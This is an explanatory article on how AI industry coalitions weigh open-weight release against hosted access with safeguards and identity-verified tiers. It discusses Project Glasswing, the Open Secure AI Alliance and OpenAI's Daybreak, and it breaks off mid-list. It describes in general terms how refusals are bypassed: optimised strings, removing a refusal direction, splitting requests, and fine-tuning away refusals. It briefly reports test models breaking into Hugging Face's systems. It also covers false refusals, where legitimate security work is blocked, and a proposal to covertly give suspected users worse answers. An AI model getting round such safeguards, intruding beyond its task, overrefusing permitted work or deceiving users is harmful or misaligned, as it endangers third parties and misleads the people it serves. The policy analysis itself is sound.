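# Broad access to AI and the prevention of misuse: how industry safety coalitions weigh the two

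## What broad availability means and which coalitions argue about it

Industry safety coalitions are bodies or joint projects in which AI companies work together to reduce AI's harms. Their members compete and sell different things, and most want as many people as possible to use their products. The abilities that make a model useful to most of those people can also help a few do serious harm. The coalitions, and sometimes the companies inside them, have therefore been divided over how widely a company should make its models available and with what precautions. They disagree mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and about the use of these models to break into computer systems or make biological weapons.

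Suppose two people each give a model the source code of a program that hospitals use to store patient records, and ask it to find a flaw that would let an outsider in. One is a security engineer at the company that maintains the program and wants to repair the flaw. The other is a criminal who wants to lock the records and demand a ransom. The same answer would be useful to both, and asking about their motives does little to tell them apart, because the criminal can claim to be the engineer. If the model helps both, the criminal has a way in, but if it refuses both, the engineer gets no help and the flaw remains for anyone who finds it by other means.

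A company can try to distinguish more finely between permitted and restricted uses. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, an October 2026 help page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, any user may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. But classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, may interrupt users who then test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. That will stop some criminals, but also an engineer who needs to know which of forty suspected flaws are real. A model also can hardly check whether the code is the user's own, since anyone can hold a copy of an open-source program. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a June 2026 post, Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to give everyone access to its models' strongest hacking abilities.

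Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Parts of biology are dual-use too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use of a model harder. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter requests before they reach it, or close the accounts of people who abuse it. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as disguising a request for an attack as a scene in a novel.

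Safeguards also fail when they block a legitimate request by mistake, which is called a false refusal. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, suffered an intrusion in 2026 and found that closed AI tools would not help it examine the evidence. Its staff instead used a model they could run on their own machines. NVIDIA told the story to argue for open models, but the engineer in the hospital example could face the same problem.

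How much harm a model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already had. If a model finds a software flaw that a criminal could have found in an hour with a free scanning tool, the uplift is small, however alarming the model's answer looks. Measuring uplift requires an agreed baseline, which Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* is often difficult to establish. Uplift also depends on the person, since a model may help a beginner a great deal and an expert not at all. Bengio and colleagues warn that if each new model is compared only with those already available and is only slightly more dangerous, each release can look acceptable by itself while the total risk grows considerably.

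### The range of release

AI models can be released to different degrees. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can interact with to one whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. (Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and needs to run.) These levels are based on the technical means by which users access a model. For misuse, it matters just as much which users the developer allows, so describing the coalitions' disputes requires a slightly different division.

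At the closed end, only the developer's own staff can run the model, and the company can log every request, change the model or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as an example. Outsiders could get such a model only by stealing it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this by December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Thieves could then strip the safeguards from a stolen frontier model.

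A developer can instead choose a limited release, giving the model to selected organisations before, or in place of, the general public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and named the arrangement Project Glasswing. The developer can still monitor use, update the model and revoke access, and it knows who its users are, which it cannot learn from a filter. The drawback is that everyone else has to wait or ask for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

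Most people use AI through a hosted model with safeguards. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, either by typing into a chatbot or by writing software that sends requests. Anyone with an account can use it, within the provider's terms. The provider can watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and withdraw the model altogether. When somebody discovers a new jailbreak, the provider can change the filters for all users at once. But it usually can't reliably tell who is asking, so it has to set its safeguards without knowing whether a request comes from an engineer or a criminal. When Anthropic launched its hosted model Claude Fable 5, its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the model might turn away some legitimate security work as a result.

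Identity checks offer a partial solution. Under trusted access, users who pass them get capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. The model stays on the provider's servers and may be the same one other users get, with different safeguards. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. An individual researcher can enter the lowest by showing a government identity document and describing their work. The upper two are for people who test systems by attacking them with permission, and admit only organisations. Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and can narrow or withdraw anyone's access. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers under a similar two-tier system in June, according to Axios.

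Hosting a model does not guarantee that a provider can monitor its use, however, because a provider that deletes a customer's requests immediately has little to examine later. Anthropic therefore normally requires members of the programme to let it retain their data, but it exempts some organisations that have already negotiated an exception. As a result, a provider can monitor some customers of a hosted model much more closely than others.

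Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are at the open end of the range. Anyone can download, modify and run their trained parameters if they have suitable hardware or the money to rent it, without telling the developer why. Zhang places the important dividing line in the range here. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down for copies that people already hold. Users can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests.

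Some control over a released model remains. Bengio and colleagues point out that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual abusers, though determined ones will find another copy. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Many legitimate users value this same loss of control. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to another company, and a small research group can study it or adapt it to a language that no large provider supports.

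A company that hosts a model today can publish the weights next year, but it cannot go back to hosting only once it has published them. Caution therefore has a value of its own when the risks are unclear. Waiting also has a drawback, because people who could have used the model in the meantime go without it.

### Price, source code and permission to modify

Availability is different from price. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised its partners and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. The credits made the model largely free for them at first, but members of the public could not buy access. After using the credits, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Open-weight models are available to the public and may be free to download, but users have to find a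 computer that can run them.

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Open-source software normally has a licence that places few demands on people who use or change it, and most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues mention the Llama models, which have restrictive licences and were released without training code. The research project BigScience released BLOOM's weights, data and code, but the licence still limits how people may use the model. Code and data help other researchers understand how a model came to behave as it does, but criminals do not need them, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model.

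Permission to modify a model is also a separate matter. OpenAI kept GPT-5's weights private, but Bengio and colleagues classify it as a model that customers could fine-tune, or train further on their own examples, through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could still inspect or stop that work. With open weights, the licence may forbid a modification that the user is able to make anyway. Licences restrain companies that have lawyers and a reputation to lose but do little to stop a ransomware gang, so arguments about misuse have to start from what people can do with a model rather than what its terms allow.

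### The coalitions

Several bodies bring AI companies together on these questions. They differ a good deal in size and in what they are for.

| Coalition | Start | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, universities and civil-society groups; the founders include Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft | Shared guidance on responsible AI |
| MLCommons | 2020 | AI companies, chip makers and universities | Common benchmarks for the performance and safety of AI systems |
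| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safe development and deployment of frontier models |
| AI Alliance | December 2023 | More than 200 organisations, led by IBM and Meta | Research, tools and lobbying for open-source AI |
| Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Anthropic and about 200 partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA | Finding and fixing flaws in critical software |
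| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | More than 120 organisations, among them NVIDIA, Amazon, Cisco, Hugging Face, IBM and Microsoft | Open models and tools for cyber defence |

The Frontier Model Forum is the smallest coalition and the most selective, since it admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* lists the same six companies as in May 2024, when Amazon and Meta joined, and the news list in its *Publications*, which runs into 2026, shows no later admission. Much of its work concerns misuse, since one of the four workstreams in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) covers biology and another covers cybersecurity. Its members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example.

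The AI Alliance began with more than 50 participants, as Fortune (2023) reported, and has since roughly quadrupled in size. It now consists of a research and education charity and a separate trade association. The association warns prospective members that "The other side is well-organized and well-funded", and it sees the possibility that regulation could block open-source models as a major threat. Digitalisation World's *AI Alliance launches* lists the Partnership on AI and MLCommons among the founding members, and AI Alliance's *Leadership* lists MLCommons' executive director on the charity's board. Neither organization exists to promote open weights, and participation in the Alliance is weak evidence of an organization's position on them.

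Project Glasswing is an unusual coalition because one company, Anthropic, owns the model and decides who may join. It started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June 2026. In October the company said existing members would move into the highest tier of its verification programme, so the project is becoming one level of an ordinary product.

The youngest of the six, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is a project of the Linux Foundation, which looks after much of the world's open-source software. It launched on 27 July 2026, and SiliconANGLE covered it the same day in *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). The launch drew attention partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent, as Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. Amazon joined eight days later, by which time the alliance had more than 120 members,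 according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The list of partners that NVIDIA has published since then does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

The coalitions in the table share members, so they do not divide neatly into an open camp and a closed one. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, take part in Glasswing and have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. Meta helps to lead the AI Alliance and sits in the Forum with OpenAI and Anthropic. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation were launch partners of Glasswing in April and partners of the Open Secure AI Alliance by the summer. OpenAI has not joined that alliance, but it published open-weight models in August 2025. Rivals had also worked together on security before. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity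 consortium* (2024) reported the start of the Coalition for Secure AI, which Anthropic also helped to found.

Commercial interest explains part of the overlap. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services and can also rent customers the machines to run open-weight models, so they have reason to want both kinds of model to succeed. A company that earns most of its revenue from its own hosted model stands to lose more when a free rival appears. These interests don't make any company's safety argument wrong, but they do make its signature on a founding statement weaker evidence of how it views the risks. NVIDIA itself calls for both open and closed models in its statement. Companies disagree about which models should be available, to whom and how soon, and they take three main positions.

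Supporters of open release want developers to publish the weights of capable models, so that defenders everywhere can inspect, adapt and run them without a provider's permission. Supporters of general access with safeguards would let the public use hosted models but block the most dangerous requests, lifting some of those blocks for people who can show who they are and what they do. Supporters of testing and limited release want developers to test models for dangerous abilities before launch. If a model has such abilities, selected defenders would get it first, so that they can fix the flaws they find with it before criminals have the same tool.

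## The case for releasing model weights openly

Companies had organised in favour of open release well before the disputes of 2026. When IBM, Meta and their partners launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, IBM's head of research, Darío Gil, complained that a very small number of institutions, which he declined to name, had dominated the past year's discussion of AI. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, saw the alliance as a challenge to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Less than three years later, all four of those companies had signed a letter in favour of open weights.

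Two of the AI Alliance's principles bear directly on misuse. It wants regulators not to burden open innovation disproportionately, and it holds everyone in the supply chain, from developers to users, responsible for safety. Open release more or less requires the second principle, since the developer cannot supervise what people do with the model. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it is still unsettled who is to blame when somebody modifies an open-weight model to do harm. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models.

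The AI Alliance now both lobbies for open models and tries to build them. Its trade association spends Alliance members' fees on a public campaign, briefings for Congress and a proposed AI policy framework. Under Project Tapestry, organisations in several countries are to develop models jointly and share computing power. The Alliance's chairman, Anthony Annunziata, said in April 2026 that the project was a way to build advanced AI together without giving up national sovereignty. Tapestry reached its first milestone in September, and the Alliance has since announced closer work with India and Vietnam. In August the Alliance compared today's closed AI services with the walled-off online services of the early 1990s, which open internet protocols later displaced.

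### The letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies, investors and other organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July to American policymakers. A week earlier, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, Shepard (2026) reported that policymakers in Washington had begun to discuss a crackdown on Chinese AI. OpenAI had also just disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) interpreted the letter, and the launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance three days later, as an effort to stop the government from restricting open models in response. The letter mentions neither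 Kimi K3's release nor the break-in.

OpenAI and Google did not sign *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) at first, but they added their names over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks they reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. Microsoft's copy lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon. Anthropic is not among them, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

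Many signatories stand to gain from open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that models run on, whoever trained them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the company is expanding its own open family, Nemotron, because it expects customisable AI to increase demand for its chips and software. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, many of which would like cheaper models to build on. Self-interest explains the signatures of OpenAI and Google less easily, since they earn their money mainly from closed models. But a company can sign the letter and keep all its models closed, because the requests are all addressed to the government. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that the industry opposes a ban, but much weaker evidence that 270 organisations would publish the weights of a frontier model if they had one.

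### Access, competition and control

Most of the letter is about economics, and only two of its ten paragraphs deal with misuse. The signatories begin with access, arguing that a startup or university can build on a capable open-weight model without paying to train its own, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. A small model may be good enough, for instance, for a hospital to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters.

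The savings depend on the model. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz compared prices for work with nine input tokens per output token. The median open-weight model near the frontier cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. These prices are for models hosted by someone else. An organisation that hosts a model itself has to pay for machines and the staff to maintain them, which may cost more or less than the hosted service, depending on how heavily it uses the model.

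Some users value access for reasons other than price. Tse and colleagues mention places without reliable internet, where a local model may be the only practical kind. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in December 2026, presents open weights as essential to activists who oppose authoritarian governments. Such activists have reason to avoid a service whose provider can log their requests or close their accounts.

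The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition. If many companies can adapt and sell the same model, they compete on hosting, chips and applications as well as on the model itself, which should lower prices and spread the gains. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A developer that gives its weights away can still earn money from them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access even when others host its model.

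Their third economic argument is that downloaded weights give an organisation more control. A customer of a hosted model depends on the provider's prices, rules and continued existence. An organisation that downloads the weights can keep its data on its own premises, test the model against its own needs and retain any improvements it makes. Hosted services can offer part of this by letting customers fine-tune a model. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, this captures most of the benefits of openness, and the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines, an American startup, has a commercial interest on both sides because it sells such a service, called Tinker, and also publishes open-weight models. Tinker's customers still have to send the company their data, and they lose the model if the service closes.

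These benefits are real, but they do not settle whether open release is safe, because a ransomware gang also gains from low prices, freedom from a provider's rules and the ability to keep its activities on its own machines. To conclude that governments should leave open weights alone, the signatories also need their arguments about security.

### Many examiners and few providers

The signatories argue that openness may make AI safer, because a large community can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They give no example from AI, but Thinking Machines does. By studying open weights, researchers learned that optimised strings of text can get past a model's refusals, that altering a single direction in the model's internal activity can remove them, and that refusal training affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. These findings also help developers of closed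 models, who train their models to refuse in similar ways. Tse and colleagues add that some research into how models work requires access to their parameters, which an ordinary hosted service does not provide.

That is good evidence that outside researchers need weights, but it is less clear that the public does. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers full access to a model before anyone publishes it, and such researchers could have made the same discoveries. Supporters of open release can fairly answer that a company that chooses its own examiners may leave out likely critics, and that nobody knows in advance who will notice a flaw. It could be a student with no institutional backing, who would probably not pass the vetting.

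The signatories also object that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If a provider suffers a breach, blocks a legitimate task or goes out of business, all its customers are affected at once. NVIDIA's statement founding the Open Secure AI Alliance cites the intrusion at Hugging Face as an example. An organisation that keeps a copy of a capable model on its own machines has a fallback that no provider can withdraw.

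Open weights do less to protect users from a flaw in the model itself. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few open models, a hidden bias or weakness spreads to all of them and can make them fail together. Users also have few highly capable open models to choose from. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, found in September that most of these were Chinese, and named models from four developers. If two hospitals each run their own copy of GLM-5.3, they no longer depend on one provider's servers, but a flaw from the developer's training would be present in both copies.

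The risk that a closed model's weights will be stolen is not a straightforward reason to release them, because theft is only a possibility, while publication is certain to give everyone the weights. A company that fears theft could just as well spend more on security.

### The comparison with open-source software

The argument about many examiners draws on the record of open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that 76 to 99 per cent of commercial codebases contain open-source code. In its experience, transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than obscurity, and the foundation recommends the same practices for AI, such as open review, shared tools and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities.

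Suppose the hospital's records program is open source. A researcher reads the code, finds the faulty lines and tells the maintainers privately. The maintainers release a fix, and every hospital that installs it is safe from that attack. Some hospitals will be slow, but all have a reason to update, because the old version endangers the hospital that runs it.

A dangerous ability in a downloaded model reverses this incentive. If testers discover a month after a release that the model can write working attacks on hospital systems, the developer can train and publish a corrected version, and law-abiding users may well switch. But a criminal will keep the old copy, because it still works and endangers only other people. The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

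The comparison works better when a flaw harms the model's own users. If a model leaks confidential data or writes insecure code, the people running it want a fix and will install it if they hear of it. Even then, the flaw may be harder to fix than one in ordinary software. A programmer can often find the line of code that causes a fault, but weights are billions of numbers with no labels to show what each one does. Outsiders can test how the model behaves but may not be able to find out why.

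Supporters reply that the solution is to patch the software under attack. If defenders have a model as capable as the attackers', they can find and repair the flaws in the hospital's program first, leaving attackers little to exploit. Thinking Machines similarly observes that a model too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve. This argument is strong where repairs are quick and people install them. But Thinking Machines also accepts that attackers could use the same abilities against large numbers of systems that nobody has patched yet, and biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches everyone within days.

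Supporters of open release can also question how much a given release adds to the danger. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more helpful on weapons or hacking tasks than models people could already download, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. By the same reasoning, banning one mediocre model would achieve little. This argument doesn't apply to the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of capability, because no comparable model would be available to download. Thinking Machines expects its assessment to change as its models approach the frontier.

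NVIDIA also replies more broadly in its statement that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers from seeking out powerful AI. But determined attackers are only part of the problem, and safeguards on hosted models may still prevent misuse by most people, even if experts can get past them.

### Precautions that supporters accept and reject

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance want to pair the open release of weights with safeguards, rules against malicious use, thorough testing and quick repair, and they have begun to share tools for this. The table gives a selection from the Alliance's two announcements in July and August.

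| Tool | Contributor | Use |
|---|---|---|
| NOOA | NVIDIA | Makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test, trace and audit |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Restricts what an agent can see and do |
| Garak | NVIDIA | Checks models for data leaks and jailbreaks |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE, among others | Verifies the identity of agents and services |
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores model weights in a file that cannot run hidden code |
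| Cedar | Amazon | Sets and enforces rules about what an agent may do |
| Visa Vulnerability Agentic Harness | Visa | Helps teams find security flaws and check repairs |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Classifies text and images for safety; its weights are open |

Most of these are programs that surround a model, and their makers can patch them like any other open-source software. Companies can use several of them with closed models too, so sharing them does not require anyone to publish frontier weights. They mainly help people who want to keep their own agents under control. A criminal who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Tse and colleagues think such add-on safeguards still prevent some accidents and deter unsophisticated abusers.

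The alliance also wants its members to learn from one another's failures. In August a working group that included NVIDIA, Cisco and Hugging Face was drafting guidelines called Shared AI Findings Exchange, and the Linux Foundation invited comments on them. NVIDIA says that organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses involving AI agents, and that the exchange would alert those affected, look for controls that repeatedly fail and publish recommendations. The exchange would be useful whether the models involved were open or closed.

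Supporters want governments to provide funding and to regulate with restraint. The letter's signatories ask for computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools. The alliance also asks for attack simulators. They accept legal remedies aimed at particular abuses but reject a ban on open weights, blanket restrictions on open frontier systems, and sweeping limits on training techniques such as distillation. The Linux Foundation, which acknowledges that "Openness alone does not guarantee trust," likewise recommends targeted measures against specific, demonstrated harms.

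Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for open weights because, unlike the products it suits, they cannot be recalled. Much depends on whether a result from pre-release testing would count as a demonstration of harm. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation, but they do not name any result that should lead a developer to keep its weights private, or any level of ability at which a restriction would no longer be premature, so a government that agreed with their letter would still not know when to act.

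The signatories also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Most of the strongest open-weight models were already Chinese when American companies were free to publish their own, so regulation cannot explain the Chinese lead. A ban on American releases could still widen that lead, leaving users around the world with models whose safety American developers had no influence over. Hedlin sees this as a reason for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

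Thinking Machines draws a more cautious conclusion from many of the same premises. It helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance but is not on the August list of the letter's signatories. A week after the letter, it wrote that releasing weights indiscriminately "is not a safe path forward". It would give defenders early access to a hosted model, then open monitored access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supported going further. It thinks some models may never reach the last stage, and it has not yet said what evidence would be enough.

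## The case for general access with safeguards and wider permissions for verified users

Thinking Machines treats monitored, hosted access as a stage before publishing weights. OpenAI offers its most capable models only through such access, and relaxes some safeguards for verified users. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A developer that chooses which defenders to approve has to judge whether a county hospital matters more than a water company, and it will miss organisations it doesn't know about. OpenAI prefers to set objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and automate the checks over time.

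OpenAI also thinks waiting is risky. When it began its programme in February 2026, it expected other developers to make models with strong hacking skills widely available soon, some with open weights, and it wanted defenders to have such tools first. In April it added that people were already getting more out of existing models by giving them extra computing time and better supporting software. If danger grows gradually like this, a developer can't wait for one obviously dangerous model before adding safeguards.

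A model that can break into computers can also write ordinary programs, translate contracts and explain a diagnosis. Withholding the whole model to prevent break-ins takes away all these other uses, which a developer can avoid by blocking particular requests instead.

This position suits a company that depends on subscriptions and usage fees for its revenue. It also relies heavily on the safeguards, because criminals can open accounts like anyone else.

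### The layers of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum described its members' safeguards in two reports, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) and, for biology, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Someone who asks a hosted model to write a working attack on a hospital's patient records program, for example, has to get past several safeguards to receive a useful answer.

The earliest safeguard takes effect when the developer chooses the training data, months before a user makes a request. Keyword filters and classifiers can remove documents such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. If this works, a jailbreak can't extract that information because the model never learned it. But a model that has never learned how attacks work can't help the hospital's engineer defend against them, and the biological data that might help somebody modify a pathogen also help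 researchers develop vaccines. A model may still work out dangerous methods by combining harmless material, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the conversation. Developers have also tried to make trained models forget particular subjects, but a little further training can bring the knowledge back. The Forum also lists an experimental technique of teaching a model plausible but false instructions for making weapons, which could mislead honest researchers. In 2025 developers relied more on safeguards that act after the model has learned from its training data.

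The next safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer shows it examples of requests to decline, rewards answers that human raters prefer, or has another AI system judge answers against written principles. A model trained this way will usually refuse a blunt request for help attacking a hospital. But the training changes the model's behavior without removing its capabilities, so an attacker may still get an answer by rewording the request, breaking it into steps or setting it in a different context. If the provider lets customers fine-tune the model, a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals, so the provider also has to screen customers' training data. If developers respond by training the model to refuse more readily, it ends up declining ordinary medical questions.

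Classifiers then check both the request and the answer, and some can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. A provider can build one quickly by instructing a general language model to look for harmful content, but running it on every message is slow and expensive. A purpose-built classifier takes longer to develop but costs less to run. A linear probe, a simple program that looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, costs even less. It may detect a problem when the text looks innocent, though developers generally have to retrain it for each new model.

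An attacker can get past classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts or spreading it over several accounts, but the larger problem is that classifiers also block legitimate users. Suppose criminals send 100 of every million security requests, and a classifier stops 95% of those and only 1% of the rest. It will stop 95 criminal requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A stricter classifier would stop a few more criminal requests and thousands more legitimate ones. A provider that knows who its users are can reduce these false refusals by relaxing the filter for a group in which criminals are much rarer.

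Monitoring an account over time can catch misuse that checking single messages misses. Someone who asks about login screens on Monday, database permissions on Wednesday and ways to avoid detection on Friday may never trigger a filter, but the pattern over the week looks suspicious. The provider can see that pattern only if it keeps records of what people ask, which many users don't want. Human reviewers are good at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have to read users' conversations.

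If the reviewers conclude that the user is planning an attack, the provider can end the session, close the account or go to the police. A banned user may come back under another name unless the provider checks identities. The Forum also warns that open refusals can push attackers to vary their methods, which makes their activity harder to detect. One proposed alternative is to give suspected abusers slower or worse answers without telling them. An honest scientist suspected by mistake would then receive bad information without knowing it.

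Finally, the provider can warn its competitors, so that a gang that loses one account can't simply move to another company's model. The warning needs enough detail to be useful, but not so much that other criminals could copy the methods it describes. Privacy law and commercial secrecy also limit what companies will share. In biology, there are further checks outside the AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and ask customers who they are, though in July 2025 the Forum noted that the law did not require this and not all firms did it.

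Developers use several imperfect layers because the layers should fail in different ways. If trained refusals and classifiers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if the same disguise fools both, close to one in ten still gets through. Splitting a request into innocent steps works against both, so they are less independent than they appear. Monitoring over a longer period and physical controls such as DNA screening add more protection, because attackers have to defeat them by other means.

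The Forum found in 2025 that all six members' safety frameworks included trained refusals and automated monitoring. It classed identity checks as experimental or proposed, at least for biology. Within seven months, OpenAI had based its cybersecurity programme on identity checks.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to stop attackers had long hindered defenders who send the same requests. Individuals could now verify their identity to face fewer obstacles. According to Willison (2026), they did so with a photo of a government-issued document, which the company Persona processed. Selected organisations could also get more permissive models. All users still had to follow rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

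In April OpenAI began to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs when the user has no source code. By 7 May, when OpenAI published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), there were three levels of access.

| Level | Checks | Intended work |
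|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | An ordinary account | General use, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI vets the user as a defender | Reviewing code, ranking flaws by urgency, analysing malware and testing repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Stronger verification and further controls on the account | Attacking systems with the owner's permission to test their defences |

OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a serious, already public flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user first asks for a program that exploits the flaw. At the ordinary level, a filter may block the request, or the model may decline and offer something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a website runs an affected version. A vetted defender gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, to confirm that a repair works. If the user then asks to run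 the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even a vetted defender and suggests ways to check systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack.

The request for the live attack, as OpenAI published it, contains no evidence that the user owns the website. Whether the model complies depends on what OpenAI has already established about the account. OpenAI said that its safeguards would continue to block approved users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or breaking into third parties' systems, but a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. At the highest access level, OpenAI therefore relies on vetting and later monitoring to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevent among the general public.

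In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general model, at that time GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters OpenAI normally runs around it. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI has trained specially for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

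OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each model complies with advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

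Removing the outer filters made almost no difference here, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. The low figure for Blue means that nearly all the additional risk lies in Red. Blue may still be useful for everyday defence, since OpenAI chose requests at the dangerous end of security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled one request for a program that gets past the password store on a Mac and reads a browser's cookies, which may include the ones that keep people logged in. A tester may need such a program to show a client how an intruder could take over its staff's accounts, but a thief could use the same program unchanged.

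### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's approach faced a harder case in September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or hold back release. Earlier models had reached its "High" level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach "Critical". A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

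- It can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
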